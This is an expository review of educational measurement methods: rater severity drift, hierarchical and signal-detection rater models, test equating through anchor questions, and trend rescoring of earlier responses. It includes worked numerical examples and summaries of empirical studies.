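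Rescoring old papers in a later period works for the same reason. In the Japanese experiment, each rater scored the essays in a different order, so different raters scored the same essay on different days. A day when every rater was strict would have been detectable because the essays stayed the same. Annual examinations rarely allow this comparison, since each year's raters normally see only that year's papers.

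Some programmes use returning raters to link scores between years. *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time* (O'Neill, 1999) describes how to check whether these raters keep the same positions relative to one another. If one of them moves, the analyst treats that person as a new rater and relies on the rest for the link. If two of four returning raters shift by the same amount relative to the other two, the scores fit equally well whether the first pair became more lenient or the second pair became stricter. O'Neill would look at each rater's record and trust those who had been steady in the past. If all four shift by the same amount, their relative positions stay the same and the check cannot detect the change.

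*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* follows the raters of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, and a rater's behaviour in one year was difficult, though not impossible, to predict from the year before. Past data also became less useful as raters joined and left the group. These findings are a reason to link years through fixed papers rather than trusted raters.

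Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, followed a multi-state American programme through three testing seasons, 2016 to 2018, using validity papers as the fixed reference. The Measurement Incorporated summary that put the accumulated effect of drift below one scale-score point is based on this article. They fitted a multilevel model, a regression that accounts for each score belonging to a rater, a response and a question, and then estimated how the raters' shifts would affect students' reported results. Besides the mixed results for essays, they found that mathematics scoring was fairly stable and that raters of short English answers became slightly stricter.

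The study compared raters' scores with expert scores, so it could detect a shift in the whole group. The small effect on reported scores is therefore good evidence that a well-monitored programme can hold its raters roughly steady for three years. This assumes that the expert scores were equally strict for every season's validity papers. The effect would probably be larger on an essay-only test, where no machine-scored questions dilute it.

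### Models that separate the paper from its scores

The many-facet Rasch model also overstates precision when several raters score the same work, because it treats each score as independent evidence about the student. If 50 raters score one essay, the model's estimate of the student's ability will appear very precise, even though the student wrote only one essay and might have written a better one the next day.

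Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, avoid this by assuming that each response has an unobserved true score category. The student's ability and the question's difficulty determine the chance of each category, and each rater then reports the category with some error. A rater's severity is how far their scores tend to be from the true category, and their inconsistency is how widely those scores scatter. Adding raters makes the true category of a response more certain, but it doesn't show how the student would have done on another question. Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, suggests replacing the single true category with all the possible categories, each with its own probability.

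Latent-class signal detection models also assume hidden categories, one for each score in the rubric, but they describe the rater differently. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a rater who forms an impression of a response's quality and compares it with personal cut-offs. The cut-offs measure how strict the rater is, and a single number, called discrimination, measures how well the rater can tell the categories apart. The basic version assumes that a rater separates a 1 from a 2 as well as a 3 from a 4. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) drops that assumption. *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2010) combines the two approaches by using signal detection for the rater's part of a hierarchical model.

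Park applied signal detection models and models from the family that includes the Rasch model to month-by-month scores from a teacher certification test and a high-school writing test. Both kinds of model showed changes in the raters. In simulations, changes in severity hardly affected how often the signal detection model put a response in the right category. Declines in raters' ability to tell good work from bad reduced its accuracy more. The model had estimated each rater's cut-offs and allowed for them, so this finding does not show that severity drift is unimportant in a programme that simply averages two raters' scores.

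Neither kind of hidden-category model removes the need for papers with fixed scores. If every rater began to score one point lower, a model without fixed scores could explain the change almost as well by moving most papers down a category as by treating the raters as more severe.

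## Equating test forms through shared questions

Test forms can be compared when the same students take both or when both contain some of the same questions, just as raters from different years can be compared when they score some of the same papers. Test developers build every form to one plan, with the same topics in the same proportions, but they can't predict exactly how hard a new question will be. Their errors rarely cancel out, so forms usually differ in difficulty.

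In *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) randomly split the questions in each of 1,000 real examinations from the Cambridge exam boards into two forms with some questions in common. The forms were worth about 40 marks on average. The typical pair was almost equally hard, but in the most unequal pairs the same students averaged 7 to 9 marks more on one form than on the other. Programmes that deliberately match their forms will get them closer in difficulty than a random split does, but never exactly equal.

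### Three ways to collect the data

The simplest design gives both forms to one group. In an example from Kolen, students average 72 on Form 1 of a 100-question test and 77 on Form 2, so Form 2 is five points easier. Tiredness could make whichever form students take second seem harder, and practice could make it seem easier, so half the students take the forms in the opposite order. The main drawback is that testing takes twice as long.

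In the random groups design, each student takes only one form. Invigilators hand out the two forms alternately along the rows, which makes the two groups nearly equal in ability. This design needs more students because chance differences between the groups add to the error. Moses lists the ACT, and the SAT since its 2016 redesign, among the tests that use it. The design requires an old form to be given on the same day as the new one, and some students may have seen the old questions. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods*, explain that the SAT avoided the design at that time for this reason.

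Many programmes therefore give different groups different forms and link the forms through anchor questions, which appear on both. Anchor questions that count towards the score are usually scattered through the test. They can also form a separate unscored section, which lets the programme publish every scored question afterwards. Students must not be able to tell which section is unscored, or some will not try on it.

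This design is the hardest to analyse. The result depends on how the programme converts a difference on the anchor questions into a difference on the whole test. Suppose Group A averages 72 on Form 1 and gets 65% of the anchor questions right, while Group B averages 77 on Form 2 and gets 75% right. If Group B's 10-point advantage on the anchor applied equally to the whole test, Form 2 would be 5 points harder, because Group B scored only 5 points higher. Kolen calls this reasoning an oversimplification. If a fuller analysis put Group B's advantage on the whole test at 4 points, Form 2 would be 1 point easier.

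### Chained linear equating

Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations above or below their averages. Chained linear equating, which Brennan (2006) derives in *Chained Linear Equating*, applies this rule twice. It converts a score on the new form to an anchor score, using the students who took the new form, and then converts the anchor score to a score on the old form, using the students who took the old form.

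Let *x* be a score on the new form X, *v* a score on the anchor and *y* a score on the old form Y. M stands for a mean and S for a standard deviation, and the numbers 1 and 2 after them show which year's students produced the anchor scores. The two conversions are:

*v* = M2(*v*) + [S2(*v*) ÷ S(*x*)] × (*x* − M(*x*))

*y* = M(*y*) + [S(*y*) ÷ S1(*v*)] × (*v* − M1(*v*))

Suppose the anchor is a separate section that does not count towards the score, and two years of testing give these results:

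| Year | Form | Form mean | Form SD | Anchor mean | Anchor SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | X | 51 | 10 | 21 | 4 |

The first conversion gives *v* = 21 + 0.4 × (*x* − 51), and the second gives *y* = 50 + 2.5 × (*v* − 20). Putting the first into the second gives:

*y* = 50 + 2.5 × [1 + 0.4 × (*x* − 51)] = 50 + 2.5 + *x* − 51 = *x* + 1.5

The Year 2 students averaged one point higher on the anchor, which is a quarter of a standard deviation. That equals 2.5 points on form Y, so they would have averaged 52.5 on that form. They averaged 51 on form X, so form X is 1.5 points harder, and a 60 on form X gets the same reported score as a 61.5 on form Y. The raw average rose by only one point, although the students improved by 2.5.

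Chaining assumes that each conversion would hold for the other year's students too. Other methods make other assumptions, and the results differ. Suppose that scores on the anchor and on the full form have a correlation of 0.8 in both years:

- The Tucker method predicts form scores from anchor scores by regression, which shrinks the 2.5 points to 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. The conversion becomes *y* = *x* + 1.
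- The Levine method works with estimated true scores, meaning the averages that students would get over many equivalent forms. It puts the advantage of the Year 2 students at 2.75 points, and the conversion becomes *y* = *x* + 1.75.

Brennan proves that the chained result lies between the Tucker and Levine results under conditions that real tests almost always meet. If the two groups had the same anchor average, all three methods would agree. Their results diverge as the gap between the groups grows, because an anchor is a short and imperfect measure of ability. When Benton and Carroll compared groups about 0.8 standard deviations apart, the Tucker method wrongly attributed part of the abler group's advantage to an easier form. Chained linear equating had a smaller error of the same kind, and the Levine method was more accurate.

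### Equipercentile equating

In the worked example, form X is 1.5 points harder for everyone because the standard deviations match. Real forms can differ in difficulty by different amounts for weak and strong students. Equipercentile equating allows for this by treating two scores as equivalent if the same percentage of students score at or below them. Kolen applies the method to two forms of a 40-question ACT mathematics test, using data from more than 3,000 students in a random groups design. A score of 20 on Form 2 was equivalent to about 17 on Form 1, a gap of three points, but a score of 25 was equivalent to about 23, a gap of two.

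A programme can convert scores by matching percentiles twice, first from the new form to the anchor and then from the anchor to the old form. Few students get very high or very low scores, so the conversion is irregular there, and programmes usually smooth it. In Benton and Carroll's study, the best smoothing method outperformed no smoothing in every condition they tried.

Their study also measured how much error remains after equating. For each examination, they drew two groups of students, applied 69 equating methods, and compared each result with a reference conversion based on everyone who sat the examination (at least 5,000 students). The table gives the best method's average error, as a percentage of the maximum mark, when shared questions made up a quarter of each form.

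| Students per form | Groups equally able | Groups about 0.4 SD apart | Groups about 0.8 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

On a 40-mark form, these errors range from about 0.2 to 1.1 marks. Increasing the number of students from 500 to 2,000 halves the error when the groups are equally able, but cuts it by only a fifth when their abilities differ widely. Errors in real programmes will probably be somewhat larger, since both forms in the study came from a single sitting and no anchor question could leak or go out of date between years.

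### Linking with item response theory

With at least 500 students per form, equipercentile methods did best in the study when the groups were equally able. When the groups differed in ability, methods from item response theory did best. Item response theory is a family of models that includes the Rasch model. In the two-parameter version, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on *a* × (*θ* − *b*), where *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply that chance rises with ability. A three-parameter version adds the chance of guessing correctly.

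The scale for ability is arbitrary. Doubling every *θ* and *b* and halving every *a* leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does adding the same number to every *θ* and *b*. The software sets the scale by convention, commonly by giving each group of students an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The same question therefore looks easier when a more able group answers it, and estimates from two years cannot be compared directly. Programmes put the estimates on one scale in three main ways.

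**Separate calibration with a transformation.** The programme estimates the parameters for each year separately, then uses the anchor questions to convert one year's scale to the other's. In Cook and Eignor's example, 20 anchor questions have an average difficulty of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in the first calibration, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the second. The conversion has to make these match:

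new *θ* = (1.06 ÷ 0.97) × *θ* + *B* = 1.09 × *θ* + 0.29

*B* is 0.76 − 1.09 × 0.43 = 0.29. The same formula converts the difficulties, and dividing by 1.09 converts the discriminations. The second group's average ability, which the software had set to 0, becomes 0.29, so this group's average is 0.29 of the first group's standard deviations higher than the first group's.

In concurrent calibration, the programme analyses both years' answers in one run and gives each anchor question a single set of parameters. This puts both years' results on one scale without a conversion.

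In the **fixed-parameter** method, the programme holds the anchor questions at their earlier values while it estimates the new questions, just as it can hold old essays at fixed values to measure raters. This suits a programme with a large question bank, because the anchors can come from many earlier forms.

A programme that reports raw scores on an established scale needs one more step. In another of Cook and Eignor's examples, a student with an ability of 1.59 has an expected score of 45 on the new form and 43.3 on the old, harder form. A score of 43.3 on the old form converts to 660 on a scale from 200 to 800, so a score of 45 on the new form is also reported as 660. The calculation applies to expected scores, and Cook and Eignor concede that there is no theoretical reason to apply it to the scores students actually get, but studies have found that it gives reasonable results.

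The choice of calibration method can greatly affect the fail rate. *Robust IRT Scaling* (Kim, Gao and Kim, 2017) put 45 forms of an American licensing examination, from 1992 to 2014, on one scale. For the 1,575 candidates of autumn 1992, separate calibrations linked in a chain gave a fail rate of 10.5%, and concurrent calibration gave 24.4%. The two methods gave nearly the same results for recent forms. Nobody knows the true rate, and the concurrent analysis had to run in four blocks because the software could not fit the older forms together. The examination had also changed its mix of topics and question types in 2009, and earlier research had found that concurrent calibration performs poorly when the questions don't all measure one ability. Concurrent calibration did better than separate calibration in most of Benton and Carroll's comparisons, but those forms came from the same examination,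 where this problem is smaller.

### What a good anchor needs

The traditional minimum, which Moses repeats, is for test forms to share 20 questions or 20% of the test. The number of shared questions matters more when the groups taking the forms differ in ability. In Benton and Carroll's study, with 2,000 students per form and groups 0.8 standard deviations apart, one common equipercentile method had a typical error of 6.5% of the marks when 18% of each form was shared, and 3.3% when 40% was. When the groups were equally able, sharing 40% instead of 18% reduced the error by less than 0.1 percentage points.

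**The anchor questions should have the same mix of content as the test.** Kolen imagines a test that is half "Type I" questions and half "Type II". Group A gets 70% of Type I and 80% of Type II right, and Group B does the reverse, so both average 75%. If three-quarters of the anchor questions are Type I, Group A gets 72.5% of them right and Group B gets 77.5%. The programme would conclude that Group B was abler and had taken a harder form, and would wrongly raise Group B's scores. The anchor should also be about as hard as the test on average, although Moses notes that anchor questions need not range as widely in difficulty.

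A question can be harder near the end of a test than near the start, because students are tired or short of time, so shared questions should keep the same position on each form. In pre-equating, a programme builds a form from banked questions and works out its score conversion before anyone takes it. Moses usually advises against this, because the estimates may not hold when the questions appear in a new order and beside different questions.

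Equating assumes that no anchor questions have leaked. In the worked example, suppose the two years' students were equally able and the anchor average rose from 20 to 21 only because some anchor questions had leaked. Form X, which averaged 51 against 50 for form Y, would then be one point easier, and the right conversion would be *y* = *x* − 1. The programme would still use *y* = *x* + 1.5, so every student would get 2.5 points too many, including those who never saw the leaked questions.

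### Anchor questions that change in difficulty

Questions can also change for reasons unrelated to security. *A review of the effects on IRT item parameter estimates* (2010) lists changes in teaching and curriculum emphasis alongside wording, position and exposure. Kolen adds that new medical knowledge can change a question's correct answer.

To find such questions, a programme re-estimates each anchor question's difficulty, converts the new estimates to the old scale and looks for questions that have moved more than the rest. Kim and colleagues dropped questions whose estimates differed by more than twice the typical difference. Another method, the robust z, compares each question's shift with the median shift, which a few extreme questions barely affect. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (2021) used it on a widely used American school test and flagged 4.2% to 6.9% of the questions,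 depending on the subject. NWEA, which owns the test, still concluded that its scales were stable.

A common rule of thumb for the Rasch model tolerates shifts below 0.5 logits. *How much item drift is too much?* traces this rule to work from the 1970s, which found that random shifts of this size had little effect. Small shifts in the same direction, however, do not cancel out.

The usual comparison can also point to the wrong questions. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* explains that some software forces the shifts to add up to zero. Suppose 12 of 20 anchor questions become 0.5 logits easier and the other 8 don't change. The average shift is −0.3, so the 12 questions appear to be 0.2 logits easier, and the 8 stable ones appear to be 0.3 logits harder. A programme that drops the questions with the largest apparent shifts will drop the stable ones first. If all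 20 become easier by the same amount, none stands out, and the change looks like an improvement in the students. A drift shared by all raters is hidden in the same way.

Whether to drop a shared question depends on why its difficulty changed. If it leaked or moved to another page, it no longer measures what it did, and the programme should drop it. If students now find it easier because schools teach the topic better, dropping it removes part of the improvement the test is supposed to measure. The statistics look the same in both cases, so the programme has to judge which explanation is right. Dropping questions can also make the anchor less representative of the test's content.

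Dropping an anchor question usually has a small effect on any one student. According to *Displacement measures*, from the Winsteps manual, it moves students' measures by roughly the question's shift divided by the number of anchors left. If one of 20 anchors has shifted by 1 logit, dropping it moves every student by about 0.05 logits. Because all students move in the same direction, the average moves by about as much, which can matter because the average often changes little from year to year.

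In the worked example, suppose one question accounts for 0.3 of the one-point rise on the anchor because the share of students who got it right went from 40% to 70%. Without that question, the rise is 0.7, and the estimated improvement falls from 2.5 points to about 1.75. The 0.75-point difference is small for an individual student on a test with a standard deviation of 10, but it reduces the year's reported gain by 30%. *Sensitivity of IRT Equating to the Behavior of Test Equating Items* found that keeping or dropping outlying questions affected average yearly gains more than individual scores in data from four American state programmes, with 7,128 to 17,737 students in each sample.

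Most comparisons of detection methods rely on simulated drift. *Finding Stability* (Steedle, 2022) had a better basis for comparison, because the ACT equates its forms with random groups, which gives a result that does not depend on the anchor. Two of the five methods tested, including the ACT's existing procedure, kept equating error low while dropping few questions. Programmes without random groups lack this check, but they can at least choose the rule for dropping questions before they see its effect on the results. They can also link each form to two earlier ones, as Kolen suggests, so that a bad anchor shows up as a disagreement between the links.

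### Requirements that real tests meet only roughly

Symmetry is the only standard requirement for equating that is easy to meet exactly. The conversion *y* = *x* + 1.5 reverses to *x* = *y* − 1.5, and any method that matches averages or percentiles is also reversible. Forms built to the same length and plan measure nearly the same construct with nearly equal reliability, though plans change, as the licensing examination's did in 2009.

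The equity requirement, that no student should have a reason to prefer either form, is impossible to meet in full. Cook and Eignor explain why, using an argument the psychometrician Frederic Lord made in 1977. If one form is harder, weak students bunch together near its lowest scores, and strong students bunch together near the highest scores on the easier form, so the two forms can't measure every group of students equally precisely. A student slightly too weak to pass should prefer the less precise form, because luck affects its scores more. Lord concluded that, strictly speaking, scores on forms of different difficulty cannot be equated, which leaves only forms that don't need equating. In practice the unfairness is small when the forms are close in difficulty, but Cook and Eignor warn that no method works well when they are far apart.

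Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed measures of how far a conversion falls short of population invariance, which requires the same result for every group of students. At a given score *x*, one of them is:

RMSD(*x*) = √[sum over groups of *w* × (group's conversion − overall conversion)²] ÷ SD of form Y

Here *w* is the group's share of the students. If the conversion were *y* = *x* + 1 for boys and *y* = *x* + 2 for girls, with equal numbers of each and an overall conversion of *y* = *x* + 1.5, the RMSD would be 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05. Half a point is also the usual threshold for a difference that matters, because it is enough to change a rounded score. Kolen cites two studies from 1986 in which conversions between forms of the same test were similar for a wide range of groups. The danger is greater when a programme estimates a conversion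 on unusual students, such as participants in a special study, and applies it to everyone. Moses counts this among the most serious problems in practice.

Equal testing conditions include equal scoring, which a correct answer key ensures for multiple-choice anchor questions but not for essays.

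## Human-scored anchor questions and the rescoring of earlier responses

An anchor should have the same mix of content as the test, so a test with essays should include essays among its anchor questions. But if raters have become harsher since the previous form was scored, equating will treat their harshness as a fall in ability.

### What harsh raters do to a conversion

In the example of chained linear equating, form Y averaged 50 in Year 1 and form X averaged 51 in Year 2. The anchor average rose from 20 to 21, and the conversion was *y* = *x* + 1.5. Suppose now that the separate anchor section contains essays, and that the Year 2 raters score it half a point more harshly than the Year 1 raters did. The students are exactly as good as before, but their anchor average is 20.5 instead of 21. To keep the example simple, machines score everything on forms X and Y, so those averages stay the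 same. The two steps become:

*v* = 20.5 + 0.4 × (*x* − 51)

*y* = 50 + 2.5 × (*v* − 20) = 50 + 2.5 × [0.5 + 0.4 × (*x* − 51)] = *x* + 0.25

Half a point on the anchor is worth 1.25 points on form Y, so every student loses 1.25 points. The programme would also report an improvement of 1.25 points when students had improved by 2.5. If the raters had instead been half a point more lenient, the conversion would have been *y* = *x* + 2.75, and every student would have gained 1.25 points.

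Second scoring would not detect a shift that all the raters share. The usual check on anchor questions is more useful. If the raters have become stricter and the anchor also contains machine-scored questions, the essay will seem to have become harder while the machine-scored questions will not. But that could equally mean that the students now write worse.

### Scoring last year's responses again

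Trend rescoring separates the two explanations. The Year 2 raters score a sample of the Year 1 anchor responses again, and since the responses have not changed, any change in their average comes from the raters. In the example, the Year 1 average drops from 20 to 19.5. The programme then uses 19.5 in the second step:

*y* = 50 + 2.5 × (*v* − 19.5) = 50 + 2.5 × [1 + 0.4 × (*x* − 51)] = *x* + 1.5

The right conversion returns because the same raters produced both anchor averages, and their harshness lowers both by half a point.

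The method also works when the forms themselves contain essays. Suppose the Year 2 raters' harshness also lowers the average on form X by one point, from 51 to 50. Students then need one more point of compensation, so the right conversion is *y* = *x* + 2.5. Equating with the rescored average of 19.5 gives this conversion, while equating without rescoring gives *y* = *x* + 1.25. Rescoring therefore lets a programme correct for strict raters and hard questions in one step.

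R. L. Tate warned in 1999 that inconsistent scoring makes equating inaccurate, and proposed a rescoring study as the remedy (described in Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019, *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*). Tate worked with item response theory, where a stricter group of raters has the same effect as a harder question. Having the Year 2 raters rescore Year 1 responses shows how difficult the question is under their scoring, on the Year 1 ability scale.

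Programmes also rescore earlier responses to catch drift while they can still retrain raters. NAEP's scoring software presents current raters with scored responses from an earlier assessment. NAEP also reports using sets of earlier responses to qualify raters during training. If a programme finds drift this way and retrains its raters, it has to rescore more old responses afterwards, because the first rescoring no longer reflects how they score.

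The rescored sample has to be fairly large, because in the example an error of 0.1 in its average moves every student's converted score by 0.25. If a response's two anchor scores typically differ by 2 points, rescoring 100 responses gives the average change a standard error of 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2, or half a point on form Y. With 500 responses, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points on form Y. The number of responses needed barely depends on how many students take the test, so rescoring costs far more per student in a programme with two thousand students than in one with a million.

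Rescoring assumes that raters treat old responses exactly as they treat new ones, so programmes have to mix the old responses unmarked into live work. They have to spread them over the whole scoring period, because a batch rescored in the first week will not reveal drift in the third. Rescoring also assumes that raters are equally harsh on both years' responses. If this year's students have learned a new way of answering and raters mark it down, the rescoring will miss the problem because last year's responses will contain few examples of it.

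### How the choice of old responses can create or hide drift

Programmes often do not rescore a random sample, because it may include too few responses with rare scores. If only 2% of students earned the top score last year, a random sample of 200 responses would contain about four examples of it. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023) explain in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* that if this year's students do better, many responses will earn the top score, and the programme will have almost no old top-scoring responses to check how raters award it. One solution is to draw an equal number of responses from each old score, but this makes the usual comparison of averages misleading.

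Take a one-point question with 1,000 answers, 200 of them truly correct. Each scoring is wrong 10% of the time, in both years, so there is no drift. In Year 1, raters give a 1 to 180 of the correct answers and, by mistake, to 80 of the wrong ones. If the Year 2 raters rescored everything, the results would be:

| Year 1 score | Answers | Truly correct | Given a 1 in Year 2 | Share given a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
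| 1 | 260 | 180 | 170 | 65% |
| 0 | 740 | 20 | 90 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 260 | 26% |

The average is 0.26 in both years, although 90 answers change from 1 to 0 and 90 change from 0 to 1 when rescored.

Suppose the programme rescores 100 answers that originally got a 1 and 100 that got a 0, so the old average in the sample is 0.50. On rescoring, about 65 of the old 1s and 12 of the old 0s get a 1, so the new average is 0.39. A paired *t*-test gives about −3.4, well beyond the usual limit of −2. The raters seem to have become much stricter although nothing has changed, because the sample contains too many answers that got a 1 by luck, and these tend to lose it the second time.

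Reweighting corrects the average. The programme multiplies each rescored share by the proportion of all students who had that old score:

0.26 × 0.654 + 0.74 × 0.122 = 0.26

The old average, weighted in the same way, is also 0.26.

An equal sample can also hide drift. If the Year 2 raters gave credit to 28% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the question's average over all students would rise from 0.26 to 0.40. In the equal sample, the extra leniency would almost exactly offset the false fall, and both years' scores would average 0.50.

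Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed by direct calculation that both the *t*-statistic and the rate of exact agreement can mislead in this way. The problem arises whenever a programme uses scores from one group of raters, or from a scoring engine, to choose the responses that another group will score. The three researchers also found that reweighting gives each statistic the right expected value but may not give it the sampling distribution that standard significance tables assume, so the reweighted average can be trusted more than a *t*-test based on it.

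In the example, exact agreement between the two years is 82% over all 1,000 answers but 77% in the equal sample. For NAEP questions with two or three score points, NCES expects agreement across years to be within 8 percentage points of the agreement between raters in the earlier year. For questions with four to six score points, it expects agreement to be within 10. The 5-point difference caused by the choice of sample alone would be more than half of the 8-point limit.

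Kappa is no safer, since it depends on how widely the papers' scores are spread. In an example from McClellan and colleagues, raters always confirm 90% of the original 1s and 60% of the original 0s. Kappa is 0.525 if 70% of the rescored papers originally had a 1, 0.50 if 80% did, and 0.41 if 90% did. Quadratic weighted kappa also changes with the sample. McClellan and colleagues advise against using either statistic to judge rescored papers, because a false alarm could lead to expensive, unnecessary retraining.

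### Tests that allow for the sampling plan

Even with a representative sample, a comparison of averages can miss a change in how raters use the scale. Suppose raters rescore a set of papers on a scale from 1 to 3, and ten papers go from a 2 to a 1 while another ten go from a 2 to a 3. The average stays the same, so a *t*-test shows no difference. Stuart's *Q*, a statistic from 1955, compares the share of papers at each score point, so it would reflect the drop in 2s.

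Sgammato and Donoghue (2018), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, compared the two statistics in two simulation studies. In one, they based the simulated scores on real rescoring tables from an operational test, and in the other, they tightly controlled the score distributions. Both statistics rarely raised false alarms, and both detected shifts in a single direction. When the shifts balanced out across score points, the *t*-test had little power, while *Q* still worked well. *Q* also detected almost all the drift that the *t*-test did.

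The advantage of *Q* depends on how the programme chose the papers. In a larger simulation, Donoghue and Sgammato compared three plans: equal numbers from each old score, numbers in proportion to last year's scores, and a half-and-half mixture of the two, similar to NAEP's plan. When there was no drift, both *Q* and the *t*-test raised far too many false alarms under the equal plan and usually too many under the mixture. Only the proportional plan kept false alarms near the intended rate.

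Donoghue and Sgammato tested a better approach, which Donoghue and Eckerly had proposed in 2024. It uses the second scores that programmes already collect to check agreement within a year. For each score *k*, the analyst takes the answers whose first score in Year 1 was *k* and compares their second scores from Year 1 with their new scores from Year 2. In the example, second raters in Year 1 gave a 1 to 65% of the answers whose first score was 1. If the Year 2 raters also give a 1 to 65% of such answers, they have not drifted, regardless of how many of these answers the programme puts in the sample.

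To get one verdict for the whole question, the analyst combines the comparisons:

*E* = [sum over *k* of *w*(*k*) × *d*(*k*)] ÷ √[sum over *k* of *w*(*k*)² × *s*(*k*)²]

Here *d*(*k*) is the Year 2 average minus the Year 1 average of second scores, *s*(*k*) is the standard error of that difference, and *w*(*k*) is the share of Year 1 papers with a first score of *k*. Without drift, *E* falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. In the example where the comparison of averages missed the leniency, the share given a 1 rises from 65% to 71% among papers with a first score of 1, and from 12% to 30% among papers with a first score of 0. With 100 papers at each score in both years, *E* is about 3.2, which clearly indicates drift.

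The simulation covered 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 simulated data sets each. Samples ranged from 50 to 1,000 papers, and questions had two to five possible scores. Under all three sampling plans, the combined tests raised false alarms about 1% to 2% of the time, below the intended 5%. The weighted version above detected real changes 79% of the time on average. A variant that counts how often one score is higher than another, without assuming equal steps between scores, detected them 78% of the time. These averages cover changes of very different sizes, and the tests detected changes much less often with samples of 50 papers than with large ones.

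The simulated questions had evenly spaced score points, which real rubrics often lack. The method also requires a programme to have kept its second scores from the earlier year, with enough of them at each score point. Even so, this method is preferable whenever the sample is not proportional.

### What rescoring changed on real tests

In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, Yen, Ochieng and colleagues applied Tate's method to one state's reading and writing tests, with about 1,200 students in the first year and 2,000 in the second. The writing test had 32 to 40 machine-scored questions, depending on the grade, and one essay, which two raters each scored from 0 to 5. The reading test had 75 to 93 machine-scored questions and 12 to 16 short written answers worth up to 2 points.

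Yen and colleagues linked the two years with and without the correction for raters. For writing, the correction significantly changed the estimated difficulty of the questions, which changed the number of students in each proficiency category. Raters were not consistently harsher or more lenient across grades and subjects, so no standard correction would have worked in every case.

If each machine-scored question is worth one point, written answers made up about a quarter of the marks in both reading and writing. In writing, all of those marks came from a single essay question, so a misreading of its rubric would affect all of them. The reading marks were spread over a dozen questions, and scoring errors on these could partly offset one another.

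Liao and colleagues had an unusually clean test case: an American licensing test for new educators that reused two complete forms, so the questions were the same on both occasions. Each form had 80 multiple-choice questions, worth 70% of the total score, and seven written-answer questions, worth 30%. Two raters scored each written answer from 0 to 3, and an expert stepped in if they differed by more than a point.

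To measure drift, new raters rescored the written answers of 532 candidates who had taken Form A on the first occasion and 547 who had taken Form B. The candidates' average total score, out of a maximum of about 114, fell from 85.2 to 84.3 on Form A and rose from 81.2 to 82.0 on Form B. These shifts of about 0.08 standard deviations occurred in a single programme with routine double scoring. The new raters were stricter with answers of average quality on Form A and more lenient with weak answers on Form B.

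The researchers then equated each form to its earlier use in several ways and judged the results against an equating in which two raters had rescored the old answers. Form A had 2,053 new candidates and Form B had 1,562. The table shows the typical error in raw points, including chance error from sampling. On this test, a half-point difference counts as large because it tends to change the reported score.

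| Method | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions as anchor, no rescoring | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Multiple-choice questions only, all earlier candidates | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| All questions, one rater rescoring | 0.33 to 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.31 |

Using the written answers without rescoring them was a poor choice, as the rater shifts would suggest. At the pass mark most states use, it would have changed the result for 2% of candidates on Form A and 3% on Form B, while equating through the multiple-choice questions alone changed nobody's result. However, Liao and colleagues note that a series of small shifts in the same direction could still change the passing standard substantially.

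The study used full rescoring as its benchmark, so the results show how far the other methods depart from full rescoring but cannot show how accurate full rescoring is.

### One rescorer or two

Full rescoring on Form A added 532 × 7 × 2 = 7,448 scores to the 28,742 for the new candidates, an increase of 26%. On Form B the increase was 35%. Using one rater per answer halves the extra scoring. With one rater, the typical error stayed below half a point on both forms, and nearly every pass or fail decision matched the one from full rescoring. The comparison somewhat favours the single rater, because that rater's score was also one of the two in the total used for comparison.

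Using a single rescorer did make converted scores tend to be too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of adjudication. When two scores for a strong candidate conflicted, the expert usually threw out the lower one, whereas a single rescoring leaves such mistakes in. But leaving in mistaken low scores would make strong candidates' old answers look worse, which would raise converted scores at the top instead of lowering them.

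The spread of the scores is a likelier explanation. The researchers doubled each single score to match the new candidates' totals, and this also doubled the rater's chance error. Adding two independent scores lets some of the error cancel. On Form A, the rescored totals had a standard deviation of 10.6 with one rater and 10.4 with two. On Form B, it was 9.3 to 9.4 with one rater and 9.2 with two. Equipercentile equating matches the more widely spread scores to the same distribution of old scores, so it pulls high and low scores towards the middle.

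If that is the cause, the remedy is to use one rater's score as the anchor for the new candidates too, which makes the calculation an ordinary anchor design. The alternative is to treat the old and new scorings of the same papers as two forms taken by a single group. *Single- Versus Double-Scoring of Trend Responses in Trend Score Equating* (Tan, Ricker and Puhan, 2010) examined both designs for constructed-response tests. With 792 students in the operational sample and a correlation of 0.73 between anchor and total scores, the anchor design performed about as well as the single-group design. Tan, Ricker and Puhan attribute this partly to those favourable conditions and call for more research before generalising from the result.

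The anchor design also requires deciding how much weight to give each of the two groups of students when fitting the conversion. *Rater Comparability Scoring and Equating* explains that this choice can be critical when a test of written answers is reused, because the rescored anchor correlates very strongly with the new form but only moderately with the old one.

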